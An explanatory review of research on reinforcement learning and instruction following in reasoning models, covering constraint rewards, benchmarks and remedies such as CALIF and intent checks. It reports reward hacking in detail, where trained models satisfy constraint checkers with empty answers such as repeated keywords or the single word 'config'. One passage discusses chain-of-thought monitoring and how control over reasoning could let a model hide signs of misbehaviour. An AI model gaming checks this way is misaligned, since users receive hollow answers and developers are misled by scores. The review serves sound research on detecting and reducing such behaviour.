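Suppose half of a model's responses comply with the instructions, and 40% of those are right compared with 60% of the others. If training eliminates only the wrong answers, compliance falls from 50% to 40%, but joint success, the share of responses that are both compliant and right, rises from 20% to 40%. Under a tight word limit, perhaps only 5% of compliant responses would be right. Compliance would then fall to 8%, while joint success would rise from 2.5% to 8%. On the prompts used in training, an ideal correctness reward can therefore lower compliance but not joint success.

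The base model that Wei and colleagues tested on MathIF fits this account. 26% of its correct responses complied, compared with 25% of all its responses, so the formula predicts almost no change. Compliance rose from 25.0% to 25.3% after training with a correctness reward.

In practice, the training problems usually come without constraints. The model learns habits that earn the reward, such as reasoning at length, and may keep them even when a user's constraints rule them out.

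*Magistral* (2025), which describes Mistral's first reasoning model, reports one such habit. Reinforcement learning on maths and code often led to responses that mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into other languages and added 0.1 to the reward when the problem, reasoning and answer were in the same language. A correct answer added 0.9, but the smaller language bonus was enough to stop most of the mixing without hurting performance on reasoning tasks.

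A similar problem affects hybrid models, which write a chain of thought only when the user turns thinking on. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) finds that when such a model undergoes reinforcement learning with thinking turned off, much of its gain in accuracy comes from reasoning that leaks into its responses. A user who turned thinking off to get a quick reply may therefore no longer get one.

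### MathIF's training experiment

Fu and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 base models in three ways. The first was SFT on the 18,000 correct solutions from QwQ-32B. The second added reinforcement learning after SFT, using GRPO with a correctness reward on about 40,000 maths problems. The third applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. They also repeated the third with an extra reward of 0.1 for responses that included the markers separating reasoning from the answer.

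In each cell below, the first percentage is the share of MathIF prompts on which the model met every constraint, and the second is its average accuracy on five maths benchmarks without constraints.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.95 / 13.59 | 10.00 / 1.21 | 9.76 / 20.68 | 9.28 / 18.91 |
| SFT | 7.86 / 23.10 | 7.86 / 4.20 | 8.09 / 29.11 | 7.86 / 14.39 |
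| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 7.62 / 32.82 | 7.86 / 12.54 | 8.57 / 40.65 | 7.14 / 24.71 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 10.48 / 28.39 | 9.52 / 14.58 | 7.85 / 32.61 | 8.33 / 24.88 |
| Reinforcement learning with format reward | 14.52 / 24.80 | 10.95 / 11.17 | 7.86 / 32.66 | 7.62 / 23.95 |

Reinforcement learning alone more than doubled the maths accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, but the number of prompts on which it met every constraint fell from 67 to 44 out of 420. For the other three models, that number fell by between two and eight, which could easily be noise.

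When reinforcement learning followed SFT, it raised maths accuracy by 8 to 12 points in every model and changed compliance by at most three prompts. SFT therefore accounts for nearly all of the compliance lost over the two stages. But SFT had already reduced compliance to about 8%, so reinforcement learning could not have lowered it much further.

Compliance was 16% or less in every model even before training, so the experiment is little evidence of what a correctness reward does to a finished assistant that already follows most instructions. Fu and colleagues report large losses in three finished assistants, including a fall on IFEval from 81.0% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to 58.0% for s1-32B, but all three were trained to reason with SFT rather than with a correctness reward.

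With the format reward, Qwen2.5-7B kept most of its compliance but scored 3.6 points lower in maths than with reinforcement learning alone. The way MathIF scores compliance may partly explain why the reward preserved it. MathIF's constraints apply to the main response, so if a model does not mark where its reasoning ends, the checker may apply a word limit or a ban on commas to all of its working. However, the format reward did not help the two Math models.

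Fu and colleagues do not report how often these models both follow the instructions and answer correctly. Multiplying compliance by maths accuracy gives a rough estimate for Qwen2.5-7B, assuming that the two are independent and that the model solves constrained problems as often as those in the maths benchmarks. The estimate is 2.2% for the base model, 1.8% after SFT, 2.5% after SFT and reinforcement learning, 3.0% after reinforcement learning alone, and 3.6% with the format reward. These figures are too crude to take literally, but they suggest that a correctness reward can help a user who wants both compliance and a correct answer, even when compliance falls.

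A larger base model lost no compliance under similar training. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on maths problems and a correctness reward. Its average on four maths benchmarks rose from 27.7% to 53.8%, and its IFEval score rose from 69.2% to 70.0%. Two versions that learned from a teacher's solutions to the same problems fell to about 42% on IFEval. Before training, this base model followed instructions far better than Qwen2.5-7B did, so its compliance had more room to fall. Wei and colleagues also found no loss on MathIF, which, unlike IFEval, tests whether a model complies while solving a hard problem.

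There is less evidence on finished assistants. Mistral trained Magistral Medium from Mistral Medium 3 with reinforcement learning alone. *Magistral* reports that reinforcement learning on text maintained or improved instruction following, but the reward also covered format, length and language, so this result does not isolate the effect of rewarding correct answers.

### Longer reasoning as a possible cause

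Fu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of thought puts more text between the constraint and the final answer, so the model attends less to the constraint. They sorted three models' responses by reasoning length and found that compliance fell as length increased. This correlation could appear even if length did no harm, because hard problems tend to produce long reasoning and most models comply less on hard problems.

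Two of their experiments changed the length directly. In the first, they gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B further reinforcement learning with different limits on response length. They cut off any response that exceeded the limit and gave it no reward.

| Limit in training (tokens) | Met all constraints (%) | Average maths accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before further training | 17.14 | 36.13 |
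| 1,000 | 19.05 | 28.73 |
| 2,000 | 16.43 | 36.32 |
| 4,000 | 16.91 | 40.03 |
| 8,000 | 14.29 | 39.82 |

Compliance was slightly higher with a limit of 4,000 tokens than with 2,000, although Fu and colleagues describe a consistent decline as the limit rises. Compliance at the shortest and longest limits differed by 20 prompts out of 420, which could still be due to chance. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the model gained 3.9 points in maths and complied on only one prompt fewer than before. With 8,000, it made no further gain in maths and complied on another 11 fewer prompts. It therefore makes sense to test a moderate limit before spending more on a longer one.

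In the second experiment, Fu and colleagues added the word "Wait" each time the same model was about to stop reasoning. As they raised the number of additions from two to eight, the model satisfied a steadily smaller share of the constraints on primary-school problems. The problems stayed the same, so difficulty cannot explain the decline. But forcing a model to continue after it has finished may disturb it in ways that ordinary long reasoning does not.

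Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning is also an intervention, but it changes the distance between the constraint and the answer rather than just the length of the reasoning. As described earlier, it made Qwen3-32B more compliant but less accurate. The gain in compliance fits the explanation that models comply less when the constraint is further away, although repeating the constraint might help wherever the repetition appears.

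The loss of correctness is harder to explain as a result of following the constraints. In Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, the same change lowered correctness from 51.9% to 30.0%, while the share of constraints satisfied rose only from 32.3% to 33.1%. The interruption itself therefore probably causes some of the loss. Inserting "Wait" followed by a neutral sentence would show how much.

Comparing a model's answers to the same prompt with and without a chain of thought removes much of the confounding between reasoning length and prompt difficulty. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Thinking Fails*, then correlated the change in compliance with the length of the reasoning. On IFEval, the correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.15, and most were close to zero. These results are still correlational, and IFEval's requests are simple, so they do not rule out harm to compliance from the thousands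 of tokens that a competition problem may need.

### Turning reasoning on and off

The main experiment by Li and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning itself by asking each model either to answer directly or to think step by step about the constraints first. On IFEval, 13 of 14 models satisfied fewer constraints when they reasoned. On ComplexBench, where some constraints depend on others, all 14 did. The largest drop was in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 75.2% to 59.0% on IFEval. The conference version of the paper extends the tests to more than 20 models and reports the same pattern.

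Most of these models were not trained specifically to reason, and the comparisons involving such training show much smaller losses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval without its built-in thinking and 90.2% with it. DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.2%, and its reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%. Other differences in training could explain a gap that small. The study is therefore good evidence that asking a model without reasoning training to think can make it follow instructions less well, but weak evidence that reinforcement learning on reasoning has the same effect.

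Li and colleagues also read the responses to see when reasoning helped. It often helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON, and with unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter "q" six times. In one test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to name a fashion company and repeat the request before answering. It repeated the request only when it reasoned first. Reasoning hurt when the model focused on content and missed a simple rule, such as a word limit. It also led models to add unrequested help, such as an English explanation in a response that had to be entirely in another language.

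Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran a cleaner comparison by turning the built-in thinking mode on and off in two families of models, keeping the weights and the request the same. Thinking lowered the IFEval scores of five Qwen3 models by 0.6 to 3.5 points. It raised the scores of three Hunyuan models by 1.5 to 3.3 points and left a fourth unchanged. Although these average changes were small, 10% to 20% of prompts in the Qwen3 models switched between pass and fail.

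Thinking raised the Qwen3 models' scores by 5.3 points on constraints that need counting or planning, such as a total word count. It lowered them by 8.5 points on constraints that a single slip can break, such as avoiding commas or ending with an exact phrase. Senthil Kumar formed these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so some such split was bound to appear. The four Hunyuan models provide an independent test, and all of them showed the same pattern, gaining 11 to 20 points on the first group and losing 5 to 10 on the second.

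When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of final answers of similar length, the loss on exact constraints shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. Longer answers may therefore do more harm than longer reasoning, because each extra sentence is another chance to include a forbidden comma. This comparison leaves out the answers whose length changed most, so it may understate the loss.

Another test suggests that some of the damage occurs before the model has written any reasoning. Senthil Kumar saved a model's internal activations as it read a prompt with thinking off, then copied them, one component at a time, into a run with thinking on. In cases where thinking had caused the model to break an exact constraint, the copied activations restored compliance 32% to 58% of the time on average, depending on the model's size. The distance between constraint and answer cannot be the whole explanation if changing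 the activations while the model reads the prompt can undo the failure.

Li and colleagues looked for a cause in attention. They measured the average attention that each constraint token receives while the model writes its answer:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a_j,$$

where $C$ is the set of constraint tokens and $a_j$ is the attention on token $j$. Reasoning lowered this average in most cases, and lowered it more where it also reduced compliance. But attention adds up to 1 over everything the model has read or written so far. If a model spread its attention evenly over a 100-token prompt, each token would receive 1%, and adding 300 tokens of reasoning would cut this to 0.25%. Some of the drop would therefore occur even if the model neglected nothing.

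Qi and colleagues found the opposite pattern in maths, where models attended more to constraints in failed responses than in successful ones. The two findings may not conflict, because failure means a wrong answer in Qi and colleagues' study and a broken constraint in the other. Too little attention to a constraint could lead a model to break it, while too much could lead to mistakes in the maths. Both studies are correlational, so neither establishes that attention causes these failures.

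### Remedies without retraining the model

Li and colleagues tested four ways to recover the lost compliance:

- adding worked examples to the prompt
- asking the model to check and revise its answer
- letting the model decide whether to reason
- training a separate classifier to make that decision

Checking and revising worked well for many models on IFEval. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 63.6% without reasoning, 57.7% with reasoning and 74.3% after revising. But revising made the weakest models worse and lowered most scores on ComplexBench.

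Li and colleagues recommend the classifier as the most consistent option overall, but they measure its benefit against a model that reasons on every prompt. On IFEval, most models scored slightly lower with the classifier than when they never reasoned. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, scored 69.7% with the classifier and 75.2% without reasoning. For a simple request with strict formatting, turning reasoning off may be the best remedy.

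That will not work for a hard maths problem, because the model needs the reasoning to get the right answer. The study measured only whether models met the constraints, so it does not show how much each remedy reduces task performance. One option is to let the model solve the problem with reasoning and then have it rewrite only the final answer without reasoning. This would need testing to check that the final answer is correct and meets the constraints, because the rewriting could introduce errors.

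### Newer reasoning models

A reasoning model can follow instructions well on one benchmark and poorly on another. *VerIF* (2025) reports that QwQ-32B met every constraint on 82.8% of IFEval prompts, slightly more than GPT-4o's 79.9%. On MathIF, the same model scored only 40.2%. The difficulty of MathIF's problems probably explains part of the gap, since QwQ-32B complied on 60% of the primary-school problems but only 17% of the AIME problems.

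Some newer models follow instructions better when they reason, as three of the Hunyuan models did. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a reasoning model that reached 83.1% on IFBench, where GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had both scored below 50% in 2025. It also reports that thinking mode gives higher scores on similar benchmarks. The developers trained the model with a constraint reward in thinking mode, so a correctness reward does not explain the high score. Still, the result suggests that strong reasoning need not come at the expense of instruction following.

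### Constraints on the reasoning itself

Models follow instructions about their chain of thought much less often than instructions about their answer. The *ReasonIF* benchmark tested this on six open models with 14 to 671 billion parameters. The best, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, complied in 78.7% of its main responses but only 25.0% of its reasoning traces. None of the six ever followed instructions to reason in JSON or entirely in capital letters. They did better when told which language to reason in, and DeepSeek-R1 followed that instruction every time.

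A rule about the reasoning can interfere with solving a problem more directly than a rule about the answer, because it applies while the model is still working. A model told to avoid commas in its answer can solve the problem first and then remove them. A correctness reward also strongly shapes the reasoning, because it reinforces whatever reasoning leads to right answers, regardless of style or language.

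When a model doesn't follow instructions about its reasoning, users may be frustrated, but the reasoning is more useful to a monitor. Developers check chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, and a model with good control over its reasoning could leave those signs out. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time with instructions such as reasoning about a genetics problem without mentioning the word "chromosome", and that control over the reasoning decreased with more reinforcement learning.

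Some users still have good reasons to constrain the reasoning, such as limiting its cost or reading it in their own language. *ReasonIF* tested whether fine-tuning could improve compliance by training GPT-OSS-20B on examples of its own reasoning, edited to follow the instructions. After 238 examples, compliance rose from 11% to 27% and accuracy fell from 77% to 73%, though with 300 test questions that drop could be noise. Another 715 examples raised compliance to 44%, but accuracy fell to 68%. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the training data differed from the test questions.

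Reinforcement learning could directly reward reasoning that follows instructions, but a single reward for a long response doesn't distinguish the steps that comply from those that don't. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) points out that one local mistake can lead to a penalty for the entire chain of thought. If the model writes one stray comma in 5,000 tokens of otherwise sound reasoning, training makes the sound steps less likely too. The paper instead proposes training based on small edits to the reasoning.

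## Reinforcement learning rewarded for satisfying constraints

The most direct way to make a model follow constraints is to reward it for doing so. This training raises compliance sharply, and in most of the models tested it changed maths scores by only a few points. The main side effect is that models learn to satisfy the checking program with responses that barely answer the request. Developers can limit this by also rewarding how well the response answers the request, but compliance then usually improves less.

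### The training recipe

Pyatkin and colleagues, who built IFBench, describe their recipe in detail:

1. They take requests from Tülu 3's SFT data and append up to six constraints to each. The constraints come from IFEval's 25 templates and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench.
2. They use a list of known conflicts to keep contradictory constraints out of the same prompt.
3. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and a short Python function checks each constraint.
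4. GRPO compares the total rewards of the 16 responses and updates the model.

For a prompt with $n$ constraints, the reward for a response is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,m_i\,w_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the result of checking constraint $i$, and $m_i$ and $w_i$ are a multiplier and a weight for that constraint. If the checks return 1 or 0 and the multipliers and weights are all 1, the reward is simply the number of constraints satisfied.

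This sum gives partial credit, which helps on hard prompts. Suppose a model satisfies each of five constraints 60% of the time, independently. Only about 8% of its responses would satisfy all five, so about 27% of groups of 16 responses would contain no fully compliant response. An all-or-nothing reward would provide no training signal from those groups, but the sum would still reward a response that satisfies four constraints more than one that satisfies two.

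However, no term in the sum depends on the request itself, so a string of random words can receive as high a reward as a careful answer.

### Gains and costs

Pyatkin and colleagues applied this training to the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B, with these results:

| Benchmark | Before | After constraint training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 21.3 |
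| GSM8K | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BBH | 68.7 | 68.9 |

The fall of about one point on GSM8K could be noise. But Tülu 3's final RLVR stage had raised that score to 87.6, so replacing that stage with constraint training loses about four points in maths. The fall on MMLU is small but probably real, since that benchmark has thousands of questions.

By far the largest loss is on AlpacaEval, where the score fell by more than a third. AlpacaEval consists of general requests, so the damage extends beyond prompts like those used in training.

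Constraint training alone also seems a poor way to turn a base model into an assistant. After the same kind of training, the base model Qwen2.5-7B scored 87.8 on IFEval and 53.7 on IFBench, but only 15.3 on GSM8K and 1.1 on AlpacaEval. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the low scores to the lack of other post-training. They give no scores from before the training, so it is unclear whether the constraint reward damaged the model's maths ability or only failed to elicit it. Wei and colleagues also consider how constraint training affects later maths training, which matters for the order of training stages.

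### What carries over to new constraints

The gain of 19 points on IFBench shows that the training teaches more than IFEval's templates. Tülu 3 improved most on constraints about individual words, from 7.0% to 48.1%. Its scores also rose from 13.3% to 36.7% on sentences, 35.2% to 64.3% on format and 45.3% to 53.1% on counting. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote their new training constraints to teach basic skills such as counting and copying, which IFBench also tests. The result is therefore stronger evidence of transfer to new rules that use familiar skills than of transfer to new skills.

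Several choices about the training data affected how well the model generalised:

- **Constraints per prompt.** Training with up to five or six constraints worked better than training with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two.
- **Variety.** More types of constraint helped. Adding more of IFEval's own templates raised IFEval scores but had little effect on IFBench.
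- **Range of values.** When training limited responses to between 20 and 40 sentences and the test set limits between 1 and 20, the model did worse than with matching ranges. A wider range that included the test values worked as well as a matching one, and often better.
- **Missing categories.** Leaving out length or keyword constraints hurt IFEval scores most. Leaving out constraints on capital letters or format made almost no difference, perhaps because other constraints teach similar skills or because the model already handled these well.

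Reasoning before answering may also help. During constraint training, the base versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 learned to reason before answering, and they scored 46.6 to 54.1 on IFBench. Models from the same families that had already been post-trained scored 44.6 to 45.9. The two groups differed in starting point and prompt format, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

Models also satisfy constraints more easily when they already have an answer to rewrite. After constraint training on ordinary prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.9 on IFBench when it had to answer and satisfy the constraints at the same time, but 71.7 when it only had to rewrite an existing answer. Adding rewriting tasks to the training data raised the first score to 54.8. These scores do not measure whether the rewritten answers were still good.

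### Compliance without an answer

In one training problem, a flower shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each. Each 1-yuan price cut sells another 25 pots a day, and the user asks which cut maximises the daily profit. The answer is 19.60 yuan, for a profit of 10,404 yuan. The prompt also requires at least 972 words, several keywords and at least six highlighted sections. In a response shown by Pyatkin and colleagues, a trained model repeats the required keywords in bold over and over instead of solving the problem.

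This is reward hacking, in which the model earns the reward without doing what the developer wanted. To see how common the problem was, Pyatkin and colleagues removed the constraints from the requests and had GPT-4.1 rate how well the responses answered what remained. On both IFEval and IFBench, the model's responses were rated lower after constraint training than before.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, similarly found that frontier models that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. They measured constraint satisfaction with IFBench's own checks, and response quality by averaging 1-to-10 ratings from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the models they compared answered the same requests well without the constraints, and the most compliant models lost the most quality when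 constraints were added.

In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a full explanation that scored 9.33 when given only the request. When also told to include exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which scored 2.00 but counts as a success on IFBench. A good explanation could still have met the constraint, since most of it can be written without numbers.

Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3 checkpoints from both the DPO and RLVR stages, which allows a comparison of the models before and after RLVR. In all three matched pairs that Yoon and colleagues tested, the RLVR checkpoint satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. The RLVR stage also trained the models on maths, code and general chat, so these pairs do not isolate the effect of the constraint reward.

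Yoon and colleagues trained models with a reward for satisfying constraints alone, using about 95,000 of the prompts that Pyatkin and colleagues had released. They used Tülu 3 8B and Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each Qwen3 model with thinking on and off. Averaged over these five settings, constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell most on constraints about individual words, the category where Tülu 3 had gained most on IFBench.

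### Is the loss of quality unavoidable?

Some constraints make a worse answer inevitable. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet, and they acknowledge that their constraints may sometimes seem contrived. They checked IFBench by hand to avoid prompts where a model couldn't satisfy both the request and the constraint. But a prompt can pass that check even if the best compliant answer is much worse than an unconstrained one.

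This could produce the pattern among frontier models without any reward hacking. Suppose the best compliant answer to each prompt deserves a 6, and an answer that ignores the constraint deserves a 9. A model that complies 20% of the time would average 8.4, and one that complies 80% of the time would average 6.6. The second model would look worse even if each of its compliant answers was as good as the constraint allowed.

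The controlled experiments provide better evidence because they include prompts on which a model satisfied the constraint both before and after training. Quality still fell by an average of 1.26 points on those prompts. The constraint cannot explain this loss, since the original model had given better answers that satisfied it.

For example, one user asked what a piece of Python code does and required that no word appear more than five times in the answer. Qwen3's original answer explained the code, satisfied the constraint and scored 7. After constraint training, the model's entire answer was the word "config", which scored 1.

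On prompts where the model complied only after training, quality fell by 2.05 points. This loss is harder to interpret, because the model gave no compliant answer before training to compare with, and part of the loss may come from the difficulty of satisfying the constraint.

A second objection is that language models rated the answers. The judges were told to consider depth and creativity, which may favour longer responses, and constraint training cut Qwen3-1.7B's average response from 485 tokens to 152. Their instructions also mention conformity to the constraints, so the score doesn't only measure how well a response answers the request. Human ratings would help show how large the loss is. But the judges' preferences can't account for the whole effect, because no reasonable judge would accept "config" as an explanation of a function.

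Maths answers can be checked for correctness without a judge. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues described earlier, a constraint reward changed correctness by less than three points and raised joint success by more than half on both benchmarks. Constraint training can therefore help a user who wants an answer that is both correct and compliant, at least when the model does not learn to skip the task.

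### CALIF

To prevent empty answers, Yoon and colleagues developed CALIF, which gives a bonus to compliant responses that would also be plausible answers to the request without its constraints. The idea comes from Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and a response $y$,

$$p(y \mid x,c) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x,y).$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to": the only factor left out is the same for every response. The most probable response is therefore the one that maximises

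$$\log p(c \mid x,y) + \log p(y \mid x).$$

The first term is high when the response satisfies the constraints, which the checking program can verify. The second is high when the response is a likely answer to the request alone. Ordinary constraint training leaves out the second term.

To estimate it, Yoon and colleagues use the model as it was before reinforcement learning, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and calculate the average log-probability of the response's tokens:

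$$\ell(y;x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before token $t$. A value of −1.2 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 30%, and a value of −5.0 to about 0.7%. A string of unrelated keywords gets a very low value because a model would hardly ever write it in reply to the request.

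Rewarding high values directly does not work, because repetitive text is also highly predictable. CALIF therefore uses two reference responses to define a normal range:

1. Before training, the model writes one response to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone.
2. The starting model scores both as answers to the request alone. The first score, $\ell_0$, is the lower bound, and the second, $\ell_1$, is the upper bound.
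3. During training, the starting model scores each new response in the same way, which gives $\ell$.
4. The reward depends on where $\ell$ falls in relation to the two bounds.

If $r$ is the share of constraints that the response satisfies, the reward is

$$r_{\text{CALIF}} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0,\\ r + \alpha & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

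The bonus $\alpha$ is 0.1 in the main experiments. If the lower bound exceeds the upper one, there is no bonus, and responses above $\ell_1$ still get zero.

Suppose a prompt has two constraints, and its reference responses score $\ell_0$ = −1.5 and $\ell_1$ = −0.9. Four invented responses would earn these rewards:

| Response | Constraints satisfied | $\ell$ | Position | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
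| Full answer | 2 of 2 | −1.2 | Within the range | 1.1 |
| List of keywords | 2 of 2 | −5.0 | Below the range | 1.0 |
| Full answer | 1 of 2 | −1.0 | Within the range | 0.6 |
| One sentence repeated many times | 2 of 2 | −0.4 | Above the range | 0 |

The compliant full answer scores only 0.1 higher than the list of keywords, and in this group GRPO would reinforce both. The small bonus matters more once most responses comply. If half of a group are compliant full answers and half are lists of keywords, dividing by the standard deviation turns rewards of 1.1 and 1.0 into advantages of +1 and −1. But the list of keywords always scores higher than the full answer that misses one constraint, so CALIF weakens the incentive to write empty answers without removing it.

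Across the five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64%, and quality ended at 4.59, slightly above its original level. It achieved about 43% of the compliance gain from ordinary constraint training without the loss of quality. In pairwise comparisons judged by GPT-5.6 Sol, CALIF's responses won 1,065, tied 213 and lost 222 against those from ordinary constraint training.

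CALIF also did better on AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, which use a language model to judge broader sets of requirements. It beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while ordinary constraint training did so in 14.

Yoon and colleagues tested each part of the method on Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off:

| Training | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Quality | Average $\ell$ | Response length (tokens) |
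| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraint reward alone | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| Bonus that grows with likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

Both bounds are necessary. Without the lower bound, the model wrote very short answers, much as it did with the constraint reward alone. With a bonus that grew with likelihood, it wrote long, repetitive ones.

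A stronger KL penalty did not work as a substitute. When Yoon and colleagues raised it until quality returned to 3.98, constraint satisfaction was only 23.00%, less than a percentage point above its starting value. The penalty discourages every change from the starting model, including those that improve compliance.

CALIF needs no separate judge, but it does need the starting model during training. Pipelines that have dropped the KL penalty may no longer keep that model in memory and would then have to load it. Yoon and colleagues did not test CALIF's effect on maths or coding, and they trained only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

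### Rewarding the answer directly

As a different remedy, Pyatkin and colleagues used a preference reward model to score each response that earned a positive constraint reward. If the score is above 7, roughly the reward model's average, the response gains 1 point. Otherwise it loses 0.5. For a prompt with one constraint, a compliant answer therefore earns 2 if it scores above 7 and 0.5 if it doesn't, while a non-compliant answer earns 0 regardless of its quality.

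This kept most of Tülu 3's AlpacaEval score and raised its IFEval score by five points. But it raised the IFBench score only to about 30, compared with 44.6 for the constraint reward alone, so most of the improvement on unfamiliar constraints disappeared. Pyatkin and colleagues report no maths scores for this model.

A language model can also judge the answers during training. Yoon and colleagues tested this with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, which gave a bonus to responses it rated above average. For Qwen3-4B with thinking on, training with the judge led to higher quality than CALIF (5.32 against 4.95) but slightly lower constraint satisfaction (41.0% against 43.3%). The judge used the same instructions in training as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the evaluation, which may have favoured this method on quality.

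In *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model checks whether a response fulfils the purpose of the request, leaving aside its constraints. The response receives a reward of 1 if it passes this check and satisfies every constraint, and 0 otherwise. An empty answer that satisfies every constraint therefore receives 0, as long as the model detects that it is empty.

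To measure reward hacking, Guo and colleagues wrote test prompts that invite shortcuts and kept them out of training. One asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets and shows the word "title" in brackets as an example. A model takes the shortcut if it copies the example instead of writing a title. With the intent check, the model took shortcuts on 7.60% of these prompts, down from 14.53%. With code checks alone, the share reached 65.74% during training. Here too, a KL penalty did not prevent reward hacking.

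Without the intent check, a model scored 90.0% on IFEval while taking many shortcuts. A developer who chose between models by IFEval score alone could therefore pick the one that hacks the reward most.

### Effects on reasoning

The training method in *VerIF* uses code to check length, format and keywords, and QwQ-32B to judge constraints such as style. The reward is the average of the two results. Using only a language model as the judge would be less reliable, because language models are poor at counting words. But code alone covers too few constraints, and training without the judge lowered the model's IFEval score from 84.5% to 74.7%.

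The table compares scores before and after training for three methods. IFEval scores are comparable within a row but not always between papers, because the evaluations differ.

| Method | Starting model | IFEval | GSM8K | BBH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code checks (Pyatkin and colleagues) | Tülu 3 8B DPO | 81.1 → 92.2 | 84.3 → 83.2 | 68.7 → 68.9 |
| Intent check (Guo and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.6 → 83.7 | 92.3 → 92.5 | 68.7 → 69.4 |
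| Intent check (Guo and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 79.5 → 87.4 | 95.4 → 95.6 | 84.2 → 83.2 |
| Intent check (Guo and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.9 → 80.2 | 83.7 → 79.3 | 67.9 → 58.7 |
| Code and judge (*VerIF*) | Tülu 3 8B SFT | 68.4 → 84.5 | 78.8 → 83.4 | 67.4 → 67.9 |
| Code and judge (*VerIF*) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 59.9 → 75.6 | 87.0 → 90.0 | 21.5 → 32.2 |

In most of these models, reasoning scores stayed about the same or rose. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which lost 4.4 points on GSM8K and 9.2 on BBH. Guo and colleagues describe its general abilities as preserved because its average over 12 benchmarks rose by 1.1 points. That average includes a jump from 22.2 to 31.8 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, which helps offset the losses elsewhere. Developers can find such losses by checking individual benchmarks as well as the average.

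The distilled model gained almost 11 points on BBH, perhaps partly because constraint training corrected the format of its answers. It started far below the Tülu model despite being better at maths, so many of its correct answers may initially have been marked wrong because of their format.

The choice of training prompts also matters, because rewarding a model for satisfying constraints on problems whose answers are not checked can lower its task performance and limit its gains in compliance. Guo and colleagues removed maths, code and logic problems from their data because their checks could not verify the answers. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the filtered data left its average over the 12 benchmarks almost unchanged, at 67.2% compared with 67.0% before. When they left these problems in, the average fell to 62.4% and compliance improved less.

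*VerIF* avoids contrived constraints by deriving many of its constraints from existing good responses, so each prompt has at least one answer that satisfies them. After this training, Tülu 3's SFT model improved from 7.9 to 22.0 on AlpacaEval, whereas the DPO model that Pyatkin and colleagues trained got worse. The constraints and the language model judge may each explain part of the difference. But the SFT model also started much lower, and the two models scored about the same after training.

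The method also generalised beyond its English, single-turn training data. The score on the third turn of Multi-IF, which includes several languages, rose from 40.3% to 54.0%. The main drawback is training time, because QwQ-32B's judgements took about 80% of each training step. Using a specially trained 7-billion-parameter judge instead gave 80.0% on IFEval with far less hardware.

### Training without a stronger judge

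Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, do not need a stronger model to judge the responses. They build each prompt in stages, adding one constraint at a time up to five. The early stages are easy enough for the model to earn some reward, which helps it learn the harder ones.

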